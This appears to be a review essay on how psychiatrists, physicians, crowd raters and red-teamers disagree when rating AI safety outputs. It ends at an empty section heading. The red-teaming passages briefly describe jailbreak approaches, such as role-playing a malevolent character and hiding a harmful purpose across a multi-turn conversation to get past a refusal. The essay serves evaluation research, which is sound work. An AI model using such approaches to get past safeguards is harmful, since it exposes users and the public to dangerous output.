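Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages. The messages varied in severity and directness and covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicide, colluding with delusions or reinforcing an eating disorder. In the least direct version of one message about drinking, the writer mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, while in the most direct version he says he is drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

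The three psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. One, boundaries, covers how clearly a reply states the model's role and limits and whether it recommends professional help. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

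| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
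| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The single-rater ICC estimates how reliable one psychiatrist's scores are. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fall below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

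After the ratings, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first and generally passed replies that avoided active harm, even if they had limited therapeutic use. Rater B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and look for help, and so failed safe replies that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. A model can't detect how isolated its users are or whom they can consult. Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional.

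Jafari and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came from coherent but incompatible outlooks, not measurement error. They doubted that more calibration or adjudication would resolve it, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view. Rater B said there was no objective test for a good response.

### Checking the scores against the rubric

The strongest evidence for this reading comes from boundaries, where rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. A rater who barely varies will lower the ICC, whether because of a firm principle, a misread instruction or boredom. The paper notes that when rater A gave a 4, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But rater C also gave a 2 to 89% of the replies to which rater A gave any other score, so A's score barely helps predict C's, and the 96% figure is weak evidence of a systematic clash.

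The negative alpha is also less informative than it looks, because a difference in the raters' average scores is enough to produce it. Jafari and colleagues took it to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But if one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1 even though neither rater's scores vary with the replies. The ICC for boundaries was small but positive, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so on average the psychiatrists' scores had a very slight tendency to rise and fall together.

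Rater C may simply have followed the rubric. As printed, a 2 on boundaries is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 is for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide which part of the wording mattered more. Rater C went by the disclaimer, while Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. If the rubric had scored disclaimers and overstepping separately, the two might have agreed on both and differed only over how much a missing disclaimer matters. They would still have a real disagreement about how an AI should present itself, but a much narrower one than a clash of clinical philosophies.

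The paper's results section also seems to reverse the harm scales. It treats high harm scores as more harm, so it describes rater C, who gave the highest, as finding the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate. But the methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor, and the appendix defines a 5 for severity as no foreseeable harm. The rating screen showed these descriptions next to each reply. Unless rater C misread them, rater C saw the least harm and rater B saw the most.

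Rater C's overall average (3.64) was the lowest of the three because of low scores on boundaries and empathy. On the other six factors, rater C was more lenient than rater B, averaging about 4.0 to rater B's 3.8. Rater C may well have had a coherent outlook, since someone can consistently believe that a reply is harmless and still poor, but the scores don't support the particular outlook that the paper describes.

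The abstract's claim that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category doesn't quite match the results either. For each risk, the paper reports how far the three experts' ratings typically fell from their average. This spread was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points), followed by suicidal ideation (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564), and it was smallest for ADHD (0.461). The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the test compared a category near the top of ten with the one at the bottom, and such gaps arise by chance more often than a single p-value suggests. Seven of the ten most disputed replies did concern suicide or self-harm. Disagreement seems to have been somewhat greater on suicide and psychosis than on milder topics.

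All these differences are small in points. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 have an average deviation of 0.44, and the study's overall average was only slightly higher, at about 0.5. The ICCs look so bad partly because most replies scored well, especially on harm, so the scores varied little. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) has a clearer example. Its four raters reached an ICC of 0.82 on how far models recognized a user's growing delusions. When the researchers calculated alpha for each model separately, it ranged from 0.84 to below zero. The negative values came from four models that never left the lowest stage of recognition, even though the raters agreed most on those models.

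The design also can't establish that the outlooks caused the scores. Only one psychiatrist held each of the three outlooks. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards, and may have been finding reasons for scores they had given on instinct. They also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would disagree with their own earlier scores. The team acknowledged that last limit and called the study an existence proof that needs replication. The study does show that trained experts can still score the same replies very differently after a calibration session.

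### A suicide-risk rubric with high agreement

Another group of clinicians agreed much more on one of the topics that had divided the psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. To compare its ratings with human ones, they recruited six licensed clinicians from Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Language models simulated the users, based on ten profiles ranging from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and the chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

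The clinicians judged whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and kept to the limits of an AI. They rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Alpha across the five dimensions was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

| | Psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | VERA-MH (Bentley and colleagues) |
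|---|---|---|
| Raters per item | 3, with different clinical backgrounds | 3 of 6, all from one company |
| Material | 360 single replies, ten risks | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, suicide risk only |
| Rubric | Eight factors, each graded 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, with ratings derived from a 30-item form |
| Alpha over all factors or dimensions | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of raters giving the same rating | about 34% | 83% |

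The choice of statistic explains little of this gap, because both teams calculated Krippendorff's alpha over all their ratings. Bentley and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for the size of each disagreement, and another that corrects for ratings their form filled in automatically. The results stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

How the ratings were spread across the categories probably explains some of the difference. The VERA-MH ratings were well distributed (34% suboptimal, 31% best practice, 24% high potential for harm and 12% not relevant), which favours a high alpha, whereas the psychiatrists' harm scores were bunched near the top of the scale. But bunching should have raised the psychiatrists' raw agreement, and two psychiatrists gave the same score only about a third of the time, while two VERA-MH clinicians matched on 83% of ratings. The psychiatrists had five categories rather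 than four, but that can't account for a difference that large.

The rubrics differed much more. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a 30-item form. Many items were about behaviour that anyone can look for in a transcript, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts or gave a specific crisis resource. The psychiatrists had to decide whether a reply showed warmth at least once (a 3 for empathy) or conveyed deep understanding and compassion (a 5).

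The VERA-MH rubric also has a rule for the question that divided raters A and C. It classes a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. A clinician who thinks the reminder is essential and one who thinks it is pointless can both apply that rule and record the same rating. As with the JailMeter annotators, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen the rule themselves.

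A weakness of this kind of rubric is that the most severe item decides the rating for the whole dimension, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up with ratings of best practice and high potential for harm. The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed less often than the psychiatrists, but a split between those two ratings was their most common kind of mismatch, at 27.5% of the 229 disagreements between pairs.

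The choice of raters may also explain part of the gap. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations. The six VERA-MH clinicians shared an employer, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that its culture and risk-management guidelines may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. The researchers also work for the company and hold equity in it, so an outside replication would be useful. Training may have raised agreement too. The VERA-MH clinicians were trained and calibrated beforehand, then received general feedback after every 30 conversations. The feedback can't be the main cause, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, but the initial training could be.

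Neither study varied the rubric, the raters or the training separately, so their separate effects remain untested. A useful next step would be to give the VERA-MH form to psychiatrists from several institutions. If alpha stayed near 0.8, the rubric would explain most of the agreement, and if it fell sharply, the shared employer or the training would look more important. It would be just as useful to have Spring Health's clinicians use the eight-factor scales. The rubric seems the most likely explanation for now, but this judgment rests on two studies that differ in nearly everything.

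### Physicians and missing information

The missing-disclaimer dispute suggests that experts may disagree when a rule doesn't cover the case. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) has a similar example. Afrasyab took conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's published set of medical conversations for testing models, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

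Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies and agreed on 37, for a kappa of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68). Afrasyab attributed some of the low kappa to uneven labels, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to them, was hardly higher at 0.50. One clinician passed 52% of the replies and the other 70%, so the second was more lenient in 11 of the 13 disputed cases.

Afrasyab suggested that both clinicians could be right. One may believe that a model should clarify before it advises, while the other accepts conditional safety advice as long as the model admits that it is uncertain. This is plausible, but he didn't interview them, and the software that deleted parts of the messages often cut them off in the middle of a word. The published pass rates imply that the whole net difference between the clinicians came from those messages. One of them asked whether "doing only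 1 line of coke s" and ended there. Gemini remarked that the question seemed to have been cut off, guessed the rest and answered no. An automated judge failed the reply for giving a confident answer, although Afrasyab thought that a clinician might accept it. Two clinicians with the same philosophy of medicine could disagree about such a reply, because the rule doesn't cover obvious guesses.

Agreement between two raters also depends heavily on who they are. Afrasyab, a physician, served as a third rater and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, with a kappa of 0.88. If he had recruited only that clinician, human agreement in his study would have looked excellent.

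A much larger body of ratings gives a different view of stable outlooks. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether replies met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the judgments went with the physician, with the criterion and with everything else:

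| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

If some physicians were generally strict and others generally lenient, the first share would be large. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. This counts against the idea that experts are consistently strict or lenient across cases, and it suggests that a panel of three can exaggerate the effect of one unusual member. But it doesn't rule out the outlooks that Jafari and colleagues described, because a physician who is strict only about disclaimers, or only about emergencies, would add mostly to "everything else", which also includes inconsistency.

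Cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had about two and a half times the odds of disagreement. Cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain had no higher odds than ordinary ones. This may be because physicians can agree that a question is medically unsettled and that the reply should make this clear, whereas each has to fill in missing details alone. Rater B in the psychiatrists' study described having to imagine who would receive a reply while knowing that a colleague might imagine someone else. A red team could remove some of these disagreements by telling its experts more about the user, though the gain might be modest, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

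The HealthBench results also give reason not to expect too much from rubrics. The choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. But HealthBench's criteria are all yes-or-no, so the result can't show what would happen if physicians switched from a graded scale to a checklist.

### Facts, quality and the other specialties

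Experts seem to agree more readily about what an output gets right than about how good it is. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts rated 192 model-written explanations of attacks on websites. Their scores for whether the model had identified the attack's intent matched 98% of the time, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalizes larger mismatches more) of 0.80. Their scores matched 82% of the time for sensitivity to context, with a kappa of 0.41, and 52% of the time for completeness of reasoning, with a kappa of 0.24, although the completeness scores almost never differed by more than a point.

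Experts' agreement followed a similar order in maternal health. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, had three medical experts rate 59 answers from a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well an answer suited local conditions and 0.14 for communication. These figures are rough because, for a given dimension, some pairs of experts had both rated as few as 8 answers. Scores were also bunched near the best mark, which lowers kappa. The average for correctness was 1.32 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3.

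Factual questions don't guarantee high agreement either. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the paper's authors used a rubric to grade model answers about software security. Their kappa was 0.41 on questions from an introductory course and 0.42 on a second dataset, and a senior author settled the differences. Grading answers about insecure code evidently leaves room for judgment, even between coauthors.

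Neither security study asked experts whether an attack succeeded and how serious it was, which is what red teams most need to know. For biology and chemistry, published figures on how far experts agree about the same model outputs seem scarce. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested whether its models could help someone create a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and had another model grade the answers. To check that grader, it compared the grader with one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's feedback. The adjusted grader may well match that expert, but a second expert would have to rate the same answers independently to show whether biosecurity specialists agree on them any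 better than the psychiatrists did.

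## Members of the public rating the same outputs

People without specialist knowledge can judge many red-team findings, such as whether a joke is cruel or a picture is degrading, and developers often pay members of the public to do so. Studies of these ratings involve far more people than the expert panels, sometimes thousands, so researchers can examine whether raters disagree because they belong to different groups or only because of individual differences.

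### Attackers who scored themselves

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to make chatbots say offensive and harmful things. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The workers made 38,961 attacks and scored each from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the workers reported success about 35% of the time.

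Three reviewers then scored 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, since raters no longer had to agree on how successful an attack was. Among the reviewers alone it was 0.55. Kappa for four raters is roughly the average over their six pairs, so kappa between attackers and reviewers must have been about 0.43. Attackers therefore agreed somewhat less with reviewers than reviewers did with each other, though kappa doesn't measure whether attackers overrated or underrated their own success.

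Some of the disagreement may have come from a lack of knowledge. Workers asked how to make bombs and methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they had the expertise to evaluate the answers.

The paper's conclusions also depended on the scoring method. The attackers' own scores showed no clear relation between a model's size and how easy it was to attack. The team also used an automated harmlessness score, trained on the same workforce's choices of the more harmful of two replies. By that score, models trained on human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were.

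### Separating groups from individuals

Suppose that the women in a study give higher harm scores than the men. Gender may be the reason, but the study may also have happened to recruit two very strict women, or the women may have seen worse outputs. To separate these explanations, researchers get many people to rate many of the same items and fit a multilevel model. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, start from a simple one:

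rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

The model estimates how much strictness varies from person to person, called the rater variance. The researchers then add the raters' age, gender and ethnicity to the model. If these traits explain why some people are stricter than others, the unexplained rater variance shrinks. A 5% reduction means that about 95% of the variation in strictness remains among people who share those traits.

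This model, like the analysis of the HealthBench physicians, gives each person a single level of strictness, so it can miss a group that is strict only about certain content. Researchers can detect such groups by separately comparing ratings on each kind of content.

### DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Google researchers Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset for such comparisons from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations by answering 16 safety questions, and a conversation counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The team dropped 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In another part, 173 raters from the US and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

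The crowd's majority verdict differed from the label given by Google's safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. The public therefore looks more tolerant than the experts, but majority voting may account for part of the gap. About a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", and a conversation that 45% of raters found unsafe still counts as safe under a majority rule.

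By one measure, Latinx raters agreed with one another more than other ethnic groups did, but by two others White raters agreed most. Small groups also made some estimates imprecise. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted multilevel models to DICES data, and for one combination of traits involving Latinx raters, its estimate ranged from about −3.8 to 3.1, where zero means no difference, so the data didn't establish the direction of the effect. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledged that they needed further work to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

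### DIVE

Two years later, a team at Google used a more balanced pool of raters for *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited the 637 people in its main analysis from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They rated the DIVE dataset, which has 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model made from it, all taken from a contest to provoke unsafe images. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair had about 32 ratings.

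Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, partly because of how Rastogi and colleagues chose the pairs. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged every pair, and the researchers gave priority to the pairs that had divided these raters most evenly. Agreement on ordinary outputs would probably be higher.

The raters scored how harmful they found each pair themselves and how harmful others would find it. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference:

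| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z (18–27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), including the one between generations, which is close to 50/50. With almost 32,000 responses, a test can detect differences far too small to matter to a red team.

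Differences on some content are larger than the averages suggest. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the verdicts. Among the 450 pairs about bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (roughly 5% to 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed. In each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit imagery), women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men would have passed.

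Rastogi and colleagues conclude that demographics are a crucial proxy for different viewpoints, especially in combination. They divided the agreement among a group's members by the members' agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole but 1.39 for its Black members, the highest of any group. Even at that ratio, if Black Generation Z raters' agreement with outsiders was near the overall 0.24, their agreement with one another was only about 0.33, and one rater's views would still poorly predict another's.

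On images involving bias, the crowd also flagged many pairs that the trained raters and two automated classifiers had passed, the opposite of the pattern in DICES. The comparison used the higher of each person's two harm scores, which makes the crowd look stricter. The team had no demographic information about the trained raters, so it couldn't separate the effects of their training from those of their backgrounds.

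### PluriHarms

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, giving 15,000 ratings. A language model wrote the prompts at controlled levels of harm, and the team favoured borderline ones. One prompt that divided raters asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The team also collected the raters' demographics and gave them questionnaires about their values, moral judgments, empathy and knowledge of AI.

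People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The model of separate traits did not include ethnicity, income, sexual orientation or the importance of religion, though some of them mattered slightly in combination with particular content. For example, ethnicity and political affiliation affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

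| Predictors in the model | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

Li and colleagues point out that rater traits could not have explained much of the variation, because most of it came from the prompts. A red team would therefore learn more about a prompt's likely rating from the prompt itself than from the rater's demographics.

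DIVE and PluriHarms both found that women tend to give higher harm ratings, but their results conflict on ethnicity, which showed the largest difference in DIVE. Their different material could explain the conflict, since almost half of DIVE was about bias. PluriHarms also had only 100 raters. Each rated about 150 prompts, which gives plenty of data on the prompts, but the sample is small for comparing ethnic groups.

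### Culture beyond demographics

A rater pool can be balanced by age, gender and ethnicity and still come almost entirely from one country. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 candidate records of research on safety data and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They placed the raters' countries on a map based on the World Values Survey, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The map also groups countries into cultural zones by their values and history.

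Across the eight datasets, adding demographics to the model reduced rater variance by an average of 5.25%, and adding cultural zones reduced it by 5.08%. In six of them, cultural zones still improved the predictions when the model already included demographics. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in the US or UK. In the dataset with the most raters, about 4,300, zones reduced the variance by 5.2% and demographics by 0.8%, although that dataset didn't record ethnicity.

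Saakyan and colleagues then divided the map into quarters and looked for items that only one quarter would consider unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. Among raters from countries that emphasize self-expression, all 5 from traditional countries called it harmful, while none of the 8 from secular countries did.

About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this definition. That figure depends heavily on the cutoff. The method counts an item as culturally sensitive if the probability of such a split is above 50%, and it includes any quarter with at least three raters. If two of three raters in one quarter say "unsafe" and raters in the other quarters clearly say "safe", the probability is about 69%, so two people's votes can make an item count as culturally sensitive. With a cutoff of 70%, the share fell to about 3%. The true share for this kind of material is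 probably between these figures, and Saakyan and colleagues call their result a rough estimate.

### Demographics or individuals

Differences between individuals seem to affect ratings more than differences between groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text. Giving the models a rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions, but training them on that person's other ratings did so by a relatively large margin. Li and colleagues likewise found that safety models predicted ratings better when adjusted to the individual.

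*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to turn examples of a person's ratings into a written description of the person's values. These descriptions contained more useful information about the raters than demographics did, and groups based on them explained more of the variation in ratings than groups based on the most predictive demographic trait. But the descriptions had an advantage because they were drawn from the raters' own ratings. PluriHarms measured values with separate questionnaires, and values and demographics together explained only 2.3% of the variation. Past ratings are clearly a better guide than demographics to how someone will rate, but the evidence that general moral values are a better guide is weaker.

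In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate the images, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.02 with people's scores. Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to 0.23. This seems to favour demographics, but the original prompt barely worked, so the improvement may be weak evidence about how well demographics distinguish one person from another.

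Recruiters for a red team can ask about demographics before rating begins, which makes recruiting across ages, ethnicities and countries a cheap way to widen the range of views. The DIVE results suggest that this helps most with content about bias. It doesn't guarantee a range of views, though, and one person can't represent a group. Even for the largest difference in DIVE, a White rater would give the higher score in about 43 of 100 random pairings with a Black rater.

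A red team that wants people who judge differently could ask candidates to rate the same 50 outputs and choose some who flag different things. It should repeat a few outputs to check each candidate's consistency, because careless raters also differ from everyone else. This short trial would probably identify people who judge differently better than a demographic form would, though none of these studies tested it as a way to recruit.

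### Inferring a rater's rules

When two people rate an output differently, their ratings don't show what each of them objects to. Interviews can help, but people may invent reasons afterwards, as the psychiatrists may have done. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer each rater's working rules from the labels alone.

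Their method first uses language models to build a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition or a request for advice, and marks which ones appear in each text. It then fits a simple model to each rater's labels. The model treats a text as safe unless the weights of the concepts present add up to enough evidence of harm or a particular combination of concepts triggers a rule. For example, a rule might classify a reply as unsafe if the conversation presents a false claim as true and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject. Because every rater's model uses the same list of concepts, the researchers can see which rules one rater follows and another doesn't.

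Oesterling and colleagues applied this to the 350 DICES conversations and compared each rater's rules with rules inferred from the experts' labels. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some raters' rules flagged a conversation because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. The researchers treated this as a misapplied instruction. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attributed these cases to unclear policy because the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

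To look for differences in values between demographic groups, the researchers inferred rules from each group's majority labels. In a conversation about a flat Earth, for instance, the chatbot answered kindly and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

People have to sort disagreements into these three kinds themselves, by comparing the inferred rules with the instructions. The evidence for different values is the weakest, because a group could also follow a different rule if more of its members misread the task. Unclear policy and different values also overlap, since anyone who clarifies whether changing the subject is acceptable has to make a value judgment. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, make no causal claim about identity and say that their method shows what people disagree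 about but not why.

They validated it mainly on language models acting as raters. In one test, they told one model, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected that difference. In another, they edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly led a rater to label them "unsafe". The inferred model's verdicts matched the rater's on most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

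Across five language models and two datasets, the inferred models matched between 71% and 83% of labels, so some results fell short of the abstract's claim of more than 80%. On one of the datasets, the rule-based version identified only 48% to 62% of the responses each rater had called unsafe.

The results for people are harder to check, because nobody knows their true rules. Oesterling and colleagues also describe using all 123 DICES raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped, so some of the inferred rules may describe careless clicking. Still, the misapplied instruction is useful to know about, because it means some of the disagreement in DICES came from people answering a different question. Correcting that mistake would make the crowd more lenient and might widen its gap with the experts.

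### Rating is not finding

In these studies, people mostly react to material that someone else has produced or selected. A red-teamer has to find the failure first, and someone good at recognizing harm may be bad at provoking it. In the Anthropic exercise, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made around 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others.

The crowd also missed whole kinds of attack. Anthropic's staff found they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but this attack did not appear in the released data. The team also saw no one ask for malicious code, although the models had learned from Python programs. More raters judging the same conversations would not have revealed either gap. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar limitation in standard tests. Of the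 210 they reviewed, 81% covered only known risks that the designers had defined in advance.

A diverse team may well search in more varied ways, but studies of ratings can't show this. The Anthropic exercise recorded what hundreds of people tried, but Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't examine whether the attackers' backgrounds affected what they found.

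## What red-teamers say about their own priorities

Before anyone can rate an output, a red-teamer has to decide what to attack, which prompts to try and when to stop. Red-teamers described those decisions in two interview studies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports 22 interviews with people who build or reuse datasets of attack prompts. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming, most of them at technology companies.

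### Search and detection

Twenty of the 22 people who worked with datasets described red teaming as a search through the prompts that someone could type. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", because nobody could try every combination of text. These participants wanted a high attack success rate, but also coverage and diversity, since a hundred successful prompts that differ by a few words reveal little more than one does. One participant added efficiency, because model access for large experiments is expensive.

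The other two described red teaming as detecting types of content they had defined beforehand. One looked for replies that contradicted earlier parts of a conversation, and the other for hate speech that users had coaxed out of a social chatbot. In this approach, people first label what counts as harmful, then typically report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged.

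Red-teamers using the two approaches can judge the same finding differently. Suppose a chatbot becomes mildly rude when users mix Korean and English in one sentence. A red-teamer searching for new attacks might report this as a way into the model that could also work for worse requests. One looking for hate speech would check the replies against the definition and probably report nothing.

The interviewers attributed the split to the participants' training. They traced the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the detection view to natural language processing (NLP). The participants' backgrounds fit this explanation poorly. Fourteen of the 22 named language models or NLP as their expertise and only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning, so at least 12 of the 20 searchers had a language background.

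Researchers' priorities may depend more on what they compete on than on their training. In *Attack Atlas*, an industry view from IBM, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) complained that academic red-teamers often stop once a single attack works and compete for the highest attack success rate. Companies expect some attacks to succeed, so they need to know which ones they are likely to face in use and what harm would follow.

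Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only one prompt and one reply at a time. The three who tested longer conversations included both participants who saw red teaming as detection, perhaps because a contradiction needs at least two replies. The third pointed out that a model may refuse a direct question about bombs but answer it after a conversation that hides the purpose. Most participants would therefore have missed any failures that appear only in longer conversations.

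### How harm gets into a dataset

Ten of the participants reused existing datasets, usually with the definitions of harm that came with them. One used OpenAI Moderation to pick out adversarial prompts from a collection of conversations, then kept only those whose responses Llama Guard classed as harmful. As the eight-judge experiment showed, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so the first step would probably have removed requests for fake news from his dataset, even though no one had decided that fake news was harmless.

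Other participants did make that kind of decision. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. He and a colleague in the field struggled to say whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics has broken the law. He and someone using the full set could test the same model and report different success rates, both under the HarmBench name.

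Participants who built their own datasets had more freedom, but they still had to rely on their own judgment. One team collected examples of social stigma by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country. Participants also disagreed on when to define the categories. One participant fixed 22 categories before testing, which kept the work systematic but could miss unexpected harms. Another read real conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk, which could catch those harms but depended more on the judgment of the person sorting.

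Most of the red-teamers trusted human judgment more than automated judges, but only eight reported using any human evaluation or inspection. Cost and scale explain much of this gap. One participant had run a competition that produced more than 2 million conversations, far too many for people to read. Another said human evaluators were very hard to recruit, and complained that researchers rarely check how good an automated judge is before relying on it.

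Participants who used human raters seldom had a rule for choosing them. Some asked students or colleagues, and one described his raters only as well educated and good at English. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only professionals could check whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Those who used human raters could have measured disagreement between them, but the study gives little sign that many saw it as worth measuring.

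The sample was narrow. All 22 participants had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, and 3 agreed to take part. They also looked for participants through public datasets and excluded projects centred on security exploits, code or images. The 20 to 2 split therefore describes people who publish text datasets and can't be extended to the professionals who break into deployed systems.

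### Inside organisations

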